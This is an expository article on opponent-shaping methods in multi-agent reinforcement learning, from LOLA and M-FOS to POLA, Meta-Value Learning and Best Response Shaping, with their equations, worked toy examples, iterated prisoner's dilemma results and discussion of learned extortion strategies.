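# Tim Cooijmans and opponent shaping at Mila: from LOLA and POLA to Advantage Alignment

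## 2017 to 2022: why learning agents defect, and the answers of LOLA, M-FOS and POLA

Tim Cooijmans is a machine-learning researcher who worked on opponent shaping at Mila, an artificial intelligence institute in Montreal. An agent that shapes its opponents takes into account that the other players in a game are learning too, and chooses its behaviour partly to influence what they learn. Opponent shaping is part of multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs share an environment and each learns by trial and error from the rewards it collects.

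In his CV, Cooijmans lists a PhD in computer science at Mila and the Université de Montréal from 2016 to 2023, with internships at Google Brain and DeepMind. Before he turned to opponent shaping, he was first author of *Recurrent Batch Normalization* (2017), a technique for stabilising neural networks that process sequences step by step, and conceived a generative model of Bach's chorales that later powered Google's first AI Doodle. He writes that gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, fails in multi-agent learning, and that he thinks this failure can teach something about learning in general.

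Cooijmans co-wrote four papers on opponent shaping, all with Milad Aghajohari and Aaron Courville. He is first author of only one, *Meta-Value Learning* (2023). Aghajohari is first author of *Best Response Shaping* (2024), with Cooijmans second of five authors, and of LOQA (2024), with Cooijmans third of four. Juan Agustin Duque is first author of *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024), and Cooijmans is listed third of seven on ML Anthology.

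The four papers build on three earlier methods, LOLA, M-FOS and POLA, which Jakob Foerster published with various co-authors between 2017 and 2022. All of this work starts from the fact that ordinary learning algorithms tend to learn to defect when they play against each other, even where cooperation would leave both better off.

### Why naive learners defect

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, the paper that introduced LOLA, used these payoffs, with player 1's first:

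| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Player 1 defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

*The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, an undated Cooperative AI Foundation article about M-FOS, describes a two-player game whose payoffs stand for years in prison. Each player earns one point more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet two defectors get −2 each, while two cooperators would get −1 each. A game with this structure is a social dilemma. It is also a general-sum game, since the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide.

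In the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), the same players meet repeatedly and remember earlier moves, so a player can reward cooperation and punish defection. Tit-for-tat, a strategy Robert Axelrod made famous, does this by cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Suppose your opponent plays tit-for-tat and each reward counts for 0.96 of the same reward one round earlier, the discount that Foerster and colleagues used. If you always cooperate, you get −1 in every round, whereas if you always defect, you get 0 in the first round and −2 in every later one. The first round has a weight of 0.04 in the discounted average and the later rounds together have 0.96, so always defecting averages −1.92, and a purely selfish player does best to cooperate.

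Learning agents mostly fail to learn to cooperate. The simplest kind, the naive learner, follows the gradient of its own return (the discounted sum of its rewards) as if the other player's policy were fixed. Its policy in the IPD consists of five probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Each starts close to a half.

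Cooperating always lowers a player's own score by 1 point that round and raises the other player's by 2. Against an opponent that reacts only to your last move, cooperating therefore improves your total score only if it raises the chance that the opponent cooperates next round by more than 1/(2 × 0.96), or about 52 percentage points. Against tit-for-tat, it raises that chance by 100 points. Against a near-random player, it raises it by almost nothing, because that player cooperates about half the time whatever you did. So when both players are near-random, both gradients point towards defection, and once both defect, neither gains by changing alone. Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, found that naive learning can reach tit-for-tat from policies close to it, but never from policies close to random.

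The Coin Game poses the same dilemma in a setting that needs neural networks. A red and a blue agent move around a small grid on which red and blue coins appear. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Two agents that pick up every coin average zero, while two that take only coins of their own colour both earn positive scores. Cooperation takes a sequence of moves, and no formula gives the return from the network's weights, so the agents must estimate their gradients from sampled games.

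### LOLA: differentiating through the opponent's next step

Foerster and colleagues' remedy was to drop the assumption that the other player stands still. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the two agents' policy parameters and V₁(θ₁, θ₂) for agent 1's expected return. A naive learner climbs V₁(θ₁, θ₂). An agent using Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA) climbs V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its return after the opponent has taken one naive learning step:

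Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

Here ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to θ₂, and η is the assumed size of the opponent's step. For small steps, the new objective is approximately V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂). The important point is that Δθ₂ itself depends on θ₁, because what the opponent learns depends on whom it is playing. Foerster and colleagues differentiate through that dependence, hold the factor ∇₂V₁ fixed, and arrive at the LOLA update, with δ as agent 1's own step size:

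change in θ₁ = δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

The term δ ∇₁V₁ is the naive update. In the correction, ∇₂V₁ measures how much agent 1 would gain if the opponent's parameters moved in a given direction. The second derivative ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how a change in agent 1's policy changes the direction the opponent will move. Their product is what agent 1 gains by steering the opponent's next step.

A small invented game, which comes from none of these papers, makes the effect visible. Agent 1 chooses a number x, agent 2 chooses a number y, and their returns are

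V₁ = y − x²/2 and V₂ = xy − y²/2.

Agent 1's payoff rises with y but falls as x rises above 0. Agent 2 does best by matching x. A naive agent 1 follows its gradient, −x, to x = 0, and a naive agent 2 follows its gradient, x − y, to y = 0. Both get a payoff of 0. If agent 1 instead uses LOLA with a look-ahead step η of 0.5, its gradient gains a correction of η times ∂V₁/∂y times ∂²V₂/∂x∂y, which is 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5. The gradient becomes 0.5 − x, so agent 1 settles at x = 0.5, and the naive agent 2 follows to y = 0.5. Agent 1 now gets 0.375 and agent 2 gets 0.125. Raising x would only lower agent 1's payoff if y stayed fixed, but here it leads agent 2 to raise y. Agent 1 still undershoots, because agent 2 will eventually match x completely and a single look-ahead step of 0.5 counts only half of that response.

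In the IPD the same correction leads to reciprocity. Zhao and colleagues observed that from near-random policies, with a large enough η, LOLA always moves towards cooperating if and only if the opponent has just cooperated, which makes cooperation worth learning for the opponent. Over 50 runs, Foerster and colleagues' pairs of LOLA agents with exact gradients averaged −1.06 a round and played tit-for-tat 81% of the time, while pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98. With gradients estimated from sampled games, LOLA's figures fell to −1.17 and 66.4%. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) reproduced the main result with the exact version in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, getting −1.04 for LOLA and −1.98 for naive learners.

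A selfish player earned more by using LOLA than by learning naively, whichever of the two its opponent used. Against a naive learner, a LOLA agent earned −1.28 and a naive learner −1.99. Against a LOLA agent, the figures were −1.04 and −1.54. Foerster and colleagues also ran a tournament against four older learning algorithms, including two versions of Q-learning. LOLA had the highest average return in the IPD but finished in the middle of the ranking in matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which the players can't gain by cooperating. They then tried to exploit LOLA with a second-order version that models its opponent as a LOLA agent. It earned −1.17 against LOLA, worse than plain LOLA's −1.04, which they read as a hopeful sign that LOLA would not start an arms race.

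The Coin Game results are less reliable. Pairs of LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, while naive learners took coins indiscriminately. But Zhao and colleagues later found that a bug in the original environment broke every tie in the red agent's favour, and they say the original figures can't be reproduced.

Even without the bug, LOLA has several limitations. The agent needs to know the opponent's parameters, rewards and learning rule. When Foerster and colleagues made it infer the opponent's policy from observed moves, the share of own-colour coins in the Coin Game dropped to about 60%. The second derivatives are noisy when estimated from samples, and the look-ahead covers only the opponent's next update. When two LOLA agents play each other, each models the other as a naive learner even though neither is, an inconsistency that a method called COLA addressed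 in 2022.

### M-FOS: learning to shape by trial and error

In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) eliminate the derivatives. They treat the learning process as a game, the meta-game, in which each move is a whole episode of the underlying game and the state consists of both players' current policies. A neural network, the meta-policy, takes that state as input and outputs the policy that its agent will play in the next episode. The opponent then updates by whatever rule it normally uses, and the meta-policy receives the episode's return as its reward.

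In the IPD a meta-game lasted 100 such moves, and Lu and colleagues trained the meta-policy to maximise the total reward. The opponent's learning is part of the meta-policy's environment, so the meta-policy can learn by trial and error how an opponent reacts over many updates, without a formula for the opponent's learning rule. They trained it with either PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, or a genetic algorithm, which mutates networks and keeps the best.

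The M-FOS agent exploited a naive learner, averaging −0.51 a round while the learner averaged −2.14. Always defecting would have guaranteed the learner at least −2, but its small gradient steps couldn't keep up with M-FOS's changes of policy. M-FOS plays something like tit-for-tat until the learner cooperates, then switches back and forth between defecting and a policy that coaxes the learner into cooperating again. Lee and colleagues reproduced this closely in two runs, with about −0.48 for M-FOS and −2.17 for the naive learner.

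To remove the advantage of speed, Lu and colleagues let the opponent see M-FOS's next policy and take a thousand gradient steps to find its best response, the policy that earns the most against it. M-FOS still averaged −0.71. It had learned extortion, a strategy first described mathematically by William Press and Freeman Dyson in 2012. An extortioner punishes defection but repays cooperation only most of the time, so the other player still does best by cooperating while the extortioner keeps most of the gain. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) recount in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of first-hand accounts of unexpected AI behaviour, that this discovery surprised the researchers, as LOLA's rediscovery of tit-for-tat had earlier.

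M-FOS also beat LOLA, by −0.73 to −2.09, which undercuts the earlier hope that LOLA was hard to exploit. But Lu and colleagues report the better of their two training algorithms for each pairing, and the win over LOLA came from the genetic algorithm. With PPO, the same pairing ended in near-perfect cooperation, at −1.03 and −1.02. How M-FOS treats a sophisticated opponent therefore seems to depend a good deal on how it is trained.

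Two M-FOS agents trained together reached −1.01 each, mostly by playing tit-for-tat, but they needed a training schedule to do so. The outcome of independent learning depends on where it starts, in the meta-game as in the underlying game, so Lu and colleagues first paired each agent with naive learners and gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents. This schedule is fragile in the Coin Game. When Lee and colleagues ran the original code, one of three runs reached the return they had set as the threshold for success.

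The other difficulty is scale. A meta-policy can easily output five probabilities, but not a neural network's weights. For the Coin Game, Lu and colleagues switched to a meta-policy that processes the last batch of games and passes a short vector of numbers to a second network, which plays the game. That version scored 44.26 against a naive PPO learner, which scored −24.62, and it scored 20.56 in self-play (training against copies of itself). *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) traces M-FOS's scaling problem to this two-part design. A later method, SHAPER, merged the two parts into a single recurrent network. M-FOS also needs a great many complete learning histories to train on, because each meta-game covers an opponent's learning from beginning to end.

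The extortion follows from the objective, so a designer who trains an M-FOS agent on its own return should expect it to extort weaker learners. If the designer can choose a different objective, the shaper can be benevolent. The Cooperative AI Foundation article describes a variant that maximises the average reward of all players, and it steered every opponent in the test to full cooperation.

### POLA: the same behaviour should get the same update

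Zhao and colleagues investigated why LOLA so often failed once neural networks replaced the five-number table. They found that LOLA's result depends on how the policy is parameterized. Two networks with different weights can behave identically, yet a single LOLA update can turn them into very different policies, because parameter changes of the same size can change behaviour by very different amounts. The problem gets worse when the agent has to infer its opponent's policy from observed moves, since the choice of opponent model then also affects what the agent learns.

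Their method, proximal LOLA (POLA), measures distance in behaviour instead. Agent 1 looks for the new policy π₁′ that maximises

V₁(π₁′, π₂′) − β_out D(π₁ ‖ π₁′)

where D measures how far the action probabilities of the old and new policies differ, and β_out sets how heavily that difference counts. The opponent's anticipated policy π₂′ solves the matching problem for agent 2: maximise V₂ against π₁′, minus a penalty for moving away from π₂. Everything in these expressions depends on what the policies do and nothing depends on their weights. If each problem has a single solution, identical behaviour before the update therefore gives identical behaviour after it. LOLA comes out as a special case, in which straight-line approximations replace the returns and plain distance between parameters replaces D.

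Solving these problems exactly is impractical, so Zhao and colleagues approximate the solutions with many small gradient steps. Their simplest version, outer POLA, keeps LOLA's single gradient step for the opponent and applies the penalty only to agent 1. They tested it on the IPD with three forms of policy: a plain table, a neural network, and a table whose entries were mixed by an invertible transformation, so it could still express every policy. The table below gives the average probability of cooperating over 20 runs, with the agent's own last move named first. Perfect tit-for-tat would be 1, 1, 1, 0, 0.

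| Method and policy | First round | Both cooperated | Defected, other cooperated | Cooperated, other defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA, table | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, neural network | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| LOLA, mixed table | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| POLA, table | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| POLA, neural network | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
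| POLA, mixed table | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

LOLA learns perfect tit-for-tat with the plain table, but with the mixed one it learns a strategy that makes little sense. POLA sustains cooperation in all three cases, though it is less strict than tit-for-tat. With a neural network, it cooperates after a defection almost half the time. Zhao and colleagues counted a run as having found tit-for-tat if the probability of cooperating after a defection stayed below 0.65, a threshold they call somewhat arbitrary.

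With recurrent networks that remember the whole history of play, POLA agents almost always cooperated with each other and usually defected against an opponent that always defects. This behavior is called reciprocity-based cooperation. LOLA agents in the same setting often learned to defect unconditionally. In a corrected Coin Game, POLA agents came close to the cooperative maximum of a third of a point per move, and did only slightly worse when they had to model the opponent from its actions. LOLA agents soon learned to defect in this game.

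POLA needs a lot of computation. In the Coin Game, one update took 200 outer steps, each containing two simulated learning steps by the opponent. Every outer step and every simulated step needed a fresh batch of 2,000 simulated games, for a total of 1.2 million games per update, and a training run took about a day on one graphics processor. The agent also needs a simulator of the game and knowledge of the opponent's rewards. The hostile opponent in these tests followed a fixed rule of always defecting, so the tests did not measure how POLA agents fare against an opponent trained to exploit them.

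In 2026, Lee and colleagues ran a nine-entrant IPD tournament that included all three methods. Mutual cooperation was worth 3 points a round. Their LOLA and POLA entrants had to infer the opponent's policy from its moves, while M-FOS had access to it. Lee and colleagues' own method won with an average of 2.18. LOLA came second with 1.96, M-FOS fourth with 1.91 and their adaptation of outer POLA fifth with 1.79, while a naive learner scored 1.64. M-FOS earned 3.88 a round against the naive learner, and POLA earned 3.75. The shapers did badly against each other, with M-FOS and LOLA earning 1.66 and 1.53, and POLA and LOLA 1.39 and 1.34, about half of what they would have earned by cooperating.

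## 2023: Meta-Value Learning, which judges policies by where learning leads

In his CV, Cooijmans describes Meta-Value Learning (MeVa) as a way to make games between several learners suitable for gradient descent by modelling the learning process itself. More specifically, *Meta-Value Learning* (Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville, 2023) seeks cooperation only where self-interest warrants it. Other researchers had produced cooperation by changing the agents' rewards, for instance by letting them share rewards or by encouraging fairness. Cooijmans and his colleagues object that such agents may cooperate "for the wrong reasons".

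The prisoner's dilemma shows why an agent's reasons for cooperating matter. A player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2, so an agent that values the other's points at more than half of its own will always cooperate, even with someone who always defects. A self-interested agent has a reason to cooperate only if doing so makes the other player more likely to cooperate later.

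### Consistency, and what it fails to fix

LOLA looks for that reason in the opponent's next learning step, but it predicts the step incorrectly whenever the opponent is not a naive learner. Cooijmans and colleagues point out a second mistake, which is that LOLA accounts for the opponent's next update but treats its own policy as fixed, although it is about to update too.

One remedy is to add levels by assuming that the opponent uses LOLA, or that it uses LOLA against a LOLA agent, and so on. Each agent still models its opponent as one level below itself, and the updates can diverge as the number of levels grows. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple game in which each extra level roughly doubles the size of the update when the look-ahead step is 1.

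COLA (Consistent LOLA) replaces the levels with a condition that both updates must meet at once. Write f₁ and f₂ for the two players' returns, θ₁ and θ₂ for their policy parameters, and g₁ and g₂ for their updates. The updates are consistent if

g₁ = α ∇₁ f₁(θ₁, θ₂ + g₂) and g₂ = α ∇₂ f₂(θ₁ + g₁, θ₂)

for every pair of policies. Each player then follows its gradient given the step that the other will really take. Willi and colleagues train two neural networks to output g₁ and g₂, and adjust them until the two sides of each equation match as closely as possible. In the IPD with a large look-ahead step, COLA learned a noisy relative of tit-for-tat and came close to the best total payoff. The match was rough, though. The remaining error was about 1 in the IPD, against practically zero in simpler games.

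Researchers had also blamed inconsistency for what they called LOLA's arrogance, its tendency to push opponents around as if it would never have to adapt to them. The Tandem game shows this behavior. Each player picks a number and earns twice that number, minus the square of the two numbers' total. Naive learners stop when the total reaches 1. With a look-ahead step of 0.1, the equations give a total of 1.31 for two LOLA agents, because each agent's update assumes the other will lower its number, and their combined payoff drops from 0 to −0.82. Consistency helps less than people had hoped, since two agents with consistent updates can still end up at 1.17, with a combined payoff of −0.40. Willi and colleagues proved more generally that consistent updates need not preserve a game's stable resting points.

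### The meta-value

MeVa keeps the consistency and looks further ahead. Let θ stand for both players' parameters together and f(θ) for their returns, which the LOLA formulas earlier called V. Cooijmans and colleagues reserve V for the meta-value:

V(θ) = f(θ) + γ V(θ′), where θ′ = θ + α ∇V(θ)

The meta-value of a pair of policies is their current return plus a discount factor γ times the meta-value of the players' policies after the next learning step. This is a discounted sum of returns over all future learning, with γ applied per learning step rather than per round of the game. With γ at 0 the agent is a naive learner, and with γ near 1 it gives returns later in learning almost as much weight as current ones. Each player updates its own parameters by following the gradient of its own meta-value, so the policies after the next learning step reflect both players' actual updates.

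The definition is circular. You need V to know where the players will go, and you need to know where they will go to compute V. Cooijmans and colleagues get around this by training a neural network that takes both players' parameters as input and outputs an estimate of V. They start from random policies and let the players follow the network's gradient for a number of steps. At each step they compute the prediction error

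δ = f(θ) + γ V(θ′) − V(θ)

and adjust the network to shrink it. Suppose γ is 0.9, the players earn −1.5 now, and the network puts the present policies at −13 and the next ones at −12. The present policies ought to be worth −1.5 − 0.9 × 12 = −12.3, so the network rated them 0.7 too low. This is temporal-difference learning, a standard technique for estimating long-run rewards, applied to the meta-game. Against an opponent with some other learning rule, the opponent's actual next policy takes the place of the predicted one.

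Meta-Value Learning follows the gradient of V because it can't compare every possible policy change directly. In Q-learning, an agent estimates a Q-value for every available action and picks the action with the highest value. Here an action is a change to all the policy's parameters, so there are infinitely many. For a small change Δ, the meta-value rises by approximately Δ times the gradient of V. If a penalty of ‖Δ‖²/2α discourages large changes, the best change is exactly α∇V. This argument requires every player to take small steps. It also doesn't guarantee that the players converge, since independent Q-learners may never do so in general-sum games, but Cooijmans and colleagues report that theirs converged reliably in practice.

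MeVa differs from M-FOS mainly in that its agents improve their policies in small steps, while M-FOS can jump to any policy at once. Cooijmans and colleagues say M-FOS learns to act with learning awareness more than it learns to learn. MeVa's network also only has to output a single number for each player.

### Looking further ahead

In the toy game used earlier to explain LOLA, agent 1 picks x and earns y − x²/2, while a naive agent 2 moves its own number y a fraction α of the way towards x at every step. For agent 1, a small rise in x costs x per unit right away. It lifts y by α at the next step, and a fraction 1 − α of that lift survives each step after that. Adding up the discounted gains and setting them equal to the cost gives the point where a meta-value player settles:

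x = γα / (1 − γ + γα)

For α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, x is 0.82, compared with 0.5 for LOLA. Agent 1 earns 0.48 instead of 0.375, and agent 2 earns 0.33 instead of 0.125. As γ tends to 1, x tends to 1, which is the best agent 1 can do against an opponent that ends up matching it. At α = 0.5, a meta-value player needs a γ above two thirds to do better than LOLA, so a short-sighted one does worse.

For their own demonstration, Cooijmans and colleagues use the Logistic Game, in which each player again picks one number. The players can settle with both numbers low or both high. By the game's formula, each earns about 3.9 at the high point and slightly less than zero at the low one, but a player at the low point gains nothing by moving up alone. Naive learners end at whichever point is nearer. LOLA only slightly widened the region from which players reach the high point, and COLA widened it more but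 overshot when its step was large. With γ above 0.9, MeVa reached the high point from every starting point surveyed. This is clear evidence that foresight helps in this game, but weaker evidence about social dilemmas, because both players want the same outcome and neither is tempted to leave it.

A harder test was a tournament on three repeated games: the IPD, matching pennies and Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and lose 100 points each if neither swerves. Each policy consisted of the usual five probabilities, and returns were computed exactly. The opponents were naive learners, LOLA, and M-MAML, which learns a good starting policy in advance and then updates it naively. Cooijmans and colleagues set γ to 0.95 and trained separate MeVa networks for naive, LOLA and MeVa opponents, so their agent did not have to infer what kind of learner it was facing. Each cell below gives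 MeVa's average return first and its opponent's second.

| Opponent | IPD | Matching pennies | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.55, −2.00 | 0.24, −0.24 | 0.96, −0.98 |
| LOLA | −1.15, −1.03 | 0.30, −0.30 | −0.23, 0.14 |
| M-MAML | −0.53, −1.99 | 0.01, −0.01 | 0.17, −0.91 |
| MeVa | −1.05 | 0.00 | −0.08 |

Two MeVa agents nearly always cooperate in the IPD and avoid crashing in Chicken, where two LOLA agents averaged −1.64. LOLA scores slightly higher than MeVa when they play each other in the IPD. (The paper's running text describes MeVa as extorting LOLA, but its table and caption show the reverse.) Cooijmans and colleagues did not test MeVa against M-FOS because the two would have to train together and the team saw no fair way to arrange that. When they retrained M-FOS with its original code, it earned −0.56 against a naive learner, almost the same as MeVa.

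Their work on matching pennies also revealed an error in the M-FOS paper. One player in this game wins when the two coins match and the other wins when they differ, so a policy that is good for one side is equally bad for the other. Lu and colleagues had trained M-MAML as player 1 but also evaluated it as player 2. Cooijmans and colleagues, who had run into the same problem in their own experiments, call the resulting M-MAML figures meaningless. With a separate model for each side, M-MAML beat naive learners by 0.10, compared with 0.01 in the original paper, and nearly drew with MeVa. The mistake doesn't affect M-FOS's results against naive learners and LOLA, or the results on the IPD, where the two sides are interchangeable.

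### Extortion as self-interest

MeVa extorts a naive learner, and its score of −0.55 is close to the most that extortion can yield. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* traces such extortion to Press and Dyson's discovery that a player who remembers only the last round can force a straight-line relationship between the two players' payoffs, whatever the other player does.

An extortioner might cooperate with probability 5/7 after you cooperate and never after you defect. If you always cooperate, you average −1.57 and the extortioner averages −0.71. Mutual defection would give you both −2, so you gain 0.43 from cooperating and the extortioner gains three times as much. Cooperation is still your best reply. If the extortioner lowers the probability to 1/2, you no longer gain from cooperating, because you average −2 whether you always cooperate or always defect. The extortioner still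 averages −0.5 if you always cooperate.

MeVa's result, −0.55 for itself and −2.00 for the naive learner, is almost exactly at that limit. Two naive learners who defect against each other earn −1.99 each, so the naive learner gains nothing by cooperating with MeVa. In plots of the learning process, MeVa immediately adopts an extortionate policy to draw the learner into cooperating, then apparently uses the learner's slow adjustment to reach the maximum.

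This result technically meets the stated aim. Cooijmans and colleagues asked for cooperation where self-interest warrants it, and a far-sighted agent that faces a pliable one has no selfish reason to share. But the aim doesn't guarantee fairness, because even with the same rewards, the outcome is fair when both players can shape each other and unfair when only one can. A designer who wants the weaker side to benefit would need to specify that separately.

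Extortion can also work against people, not just simple gradient learners. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which people played against computer programs. When the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer, the extortionate programs earned more than the generous ones, and more than half of the extortionate programs averaged above the score for mutual cooperation. Refusing to adapt may be a defence. *Outlearning extortioners* argues that "unbending" strategies can outlearn an extortioner and foster fairness, which is consistent with MeVa's reliance on a partner that gives way.

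### How much depends on the training recipe

The version of MeVa that played the tournament had several additions to the basic method. Most importantly, the network learns only the future part of the value, and the agent computes the gradient of its present return exactly. This gives the agent a useful gradient early in training, when the network's gradients are still meaningless. Cooijmans and colleagues also trained the network on many values of γ, drawn separately for each player and mostly close to 0 or 1.

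They then removed the additions one at a time in the IPD, training ten models for each variant. Replacing their exploration method with a standard one made little difference. When the network went back to predicting the whole meta-value, it had trouble starting to learn. Without the slowly changing copy of the network that supplies the prediction targets, training drifted. Predicting a single number instead of a range of likely values made the agents easier to exploit, and the researchers could not explain why.

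Agents trained with γ fixed at 0.95 learned to defect against each other, even though agents in the tournament used the same value. In theory, following the gradient of the meta-value should not require varying γ during training. Cooijmans and colleagues suggest that varying it forces the network to model policies better.

The method also has limits that no training recipe removes. The agent must see its opponent's parameters, which Cooijmans and colleagues say can be acceptable if MeVa is used only to find good policies that are then deployed without further learning. They call scale the method's main weakness. The meta-value network must process every parameter of the policies it judges, which is easy when a policy consists of five probabilities but much harder when it is a neural network with thousands of parameters or more. They did not try the Coin Game. The meaning of γ also changes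 with the learning rate and with how the policies are parameterized, a problem POLA had fixed for LOLA. Like LOLA, MeVa does not preserve a game's Nash equilibria. They also say that the approach applies to ordinary problems with a single objective, which would fulfill Cooijmans's hope of learning something general, but the paper doesn't test this.

### Later methods that watch behaviour instead of parameters

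Three later papers take the same long-term view of learning without access to the opponent's parameters. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) gives its agent a memory that spans many episodes. The agent plays these episodes in a row against opponents that learn between them, so it can see how its behaviour affects what they learn. Opponents usually learn from a batch of games at once, so a single action in one game barely changes their update. The paper's training rule, COALA-PG, adds up these small effects over the whole batch, whereas the M-FOS rule gives too much weight to the current episode. In the IPD, with the same kind of network, agents trained with COALA-PG cooperated with each other, while agents trained with M-FOS defected.

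Meulemans and colleagues also offer an explanation of how extortion can lead to cooperation. Learning-aware agents learned to extort naive learners. When two extortioners then trained against each other, each one's policy made cooperation the better reply for the other, and both became cooperative. A group of only learning-aware agents never escaped mutual defection, so the agents needed some naive partners to learn from. This might explain MeVa's odd result with a fixed γ, though neither paper tests the connection. A MeVa agent whose γ is near 0 is practically a naive learner, so drawing γ at random includes some short-sighted partners in training that fixing it at 0.95 would exclude.

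In the same analysis, LOLA agents that simulated only a few steps of naive learning cooperated, but with 20 steps they tried to extort each other and both scored badly. MeVa looks far ahead and still cooperates with itself, perhaps because it predicts its partner's real learning instead of a naive learner's. COALA-PG was also tested beyond matrix games, in a small grid world where two players harvest apples that grow only if someone cleans a river. Exploitation was less one-sided there than in the IPD. COALA-PG agents got naive partners to do more of the cleaning, but those partners earned more than they did with agents trained by rival methods.

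Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, do without separate naive learners. Their agents play half of their 100-round games against each other and half against random fixed policies, without being told which kind of opponent they face. To do well, an agent has to work out its opponent's policy during the game and adapt to it. That quick adaptation makes it open to extortion, as a naive learner is, and the pressure to extort each other again leads to cooperation. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm was enough to produce this result. When Weis and colleagues identified the opponent at the start, or removed the fixed policies, the agents went back to mutual defection. The experiments cover only the IPD, but they suggest that training with varied partners can replace much of what MeVa's explicit model of learning provides.

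Lee and colleagues returned to gradual policy changes with DUOS, the method that won the IPD tournament described earlier. They note that MeVa needs access to both players' parameters and must be fitted to each game. DUOS instead trains a network to output policy changes based on the agent's own payoffs and the moves it has observed. By the end of 50 matches, a naive learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. When they froze DUOS's policy after the first match, the learner cooperated in 14.1% of rounds, so the exploitation came from DUOS's continued policy changes. The rule they trained on the IPD also worked in Chicken and another matrix game without retraining. In the Coin Game, however, DUOS learned a rule that amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning, with no visible shaping.

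DUOS cooperated with copies of itself in 93.4% of rounds in the IPD. But in the self-play part of its training, Lee and colleagues gave each agent the average of the two agents' returns, so this cooperation comes partly from the kind of shared reward that Cooijmans and colleagues had set out to avoid.

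## 2023 to 2024: Best Response Shaping and LOQA

A LOLA or POLA agent needs more computation for every learning step it simulates, and MeVa's value network takes every parameter of both policies as input. The next two methods from Mila avoid both problems. In Best Response Shaping (BRS), the agent trains against an opponent that has, in effect, already finished learning. In LOQA, the agent assumes that its opponent favours the actions that earn it the most. Cooijmans lists BRS in his CV as a 2023 submission to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, but the paper was not public until April 2024. LOQA appeared at another conference, ICLR, in 2024, and the paper describes the method as strongly inspired by BRS.

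### The detective

POLA agents anticipate only a few of their opponent's learning steps. In *Best Response Shaping*, Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024) suspected that an opponent that optimises for longer could exploit these agents. They trained their own agent to earn as much as possible against an opponent that plays the best response to it. This makes the agent a leader that commits to a policy, and the opponent a follower that responds to it.

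In the toy game used earlier to explain LOLA, agent 2's best reply to any x is y = x. Agent 1 then earns x − x²/2, which is highest at x = 1. At that point both agents get 0.5, more than either got when agent 1 used LOLA.

No formula gives the best response in the Coin Game. An earlier method, the Good Shepherd, had a similar aim, but it required differentiating through the opponent's whole learning process or retraining the opponent for each new policy. Aghajohari and colleagues instead train a single neural network, the "detective", to approximate the best response to whatever policy it faces. They train it against the last 512 versions of the agent, with a little random noise added to their weights for variety.

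The detective infers the agent's policy from simulated play, without access to the agent's weights. For each action available to it, the detective simulates taking that action and then moving at random while the agent follows its usual policy. In the Coin Game, it uses 16 simulated continuations of four moves each. The average return for each action goes into the detective's network together with the history of the game. If the agent tends to retaliate when it loses a coin of its own colour, the average return for taking that coin will be lower.

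These simulations also carry the agent's gradient. The simulated returns depend on the agent's action probabilities, so the detective's next move does too. Write R₁ for the agent's return, aₜ and bₜ for the moves of the agent and the detective at time t, and sₜ for the state. The agent's parameters θ₁ then move in the direction

average over games of R₁ × Σₜ [∇₁ log π₁(aₜ | sₜ) + ∇₁ log π₂(bₜ | π₁, sₜ)]

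The first term is ordinary reinforcement learning, which makes the agent's own moves more likely if high returns followed them. The second term does the same for the detective's moves, which the agent can influence only by changing how it responds to them.

For the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), Aghajohari and colleagues used a six-round game and replaced the detective with a search through all of the opponent's possible moves. Their agent, a small neural network, learned tit-for-tat in an experiment with 10 random seeds.

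### How exploitable is POLA?

"Best Response Shaping" tests its trained agents in the Coin Game against Monte Carlo tree search, a planner that simulates many continuations against the agent before choosing each move. The planner approximates a best response without using the detective. Against BRS agents, it cooperated fully because it found no strategy that earned more. Against POLA agents, it earned more by defecting than it would have by always cooperating.

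BRS agents also cooperated better with copies of themselves, averaging 0.33 per move compared with 0.23 for POLA. The maximum is 0.34, which two agents get if they always cooperate. Zhao and colleagues had reported that POLA came close to this maximum, but results varied a lot in the new runs, which used POLA's published code. Four of the six POLA agents, each trained from a different seed, cooperated with their own copies, while the other two exploited cooperative partners and did badly against their own copies. Always cooperating was not the planner's best reply to any of the six. The BRS figures come from only three seeds, and each pairing of agents played 32 games.

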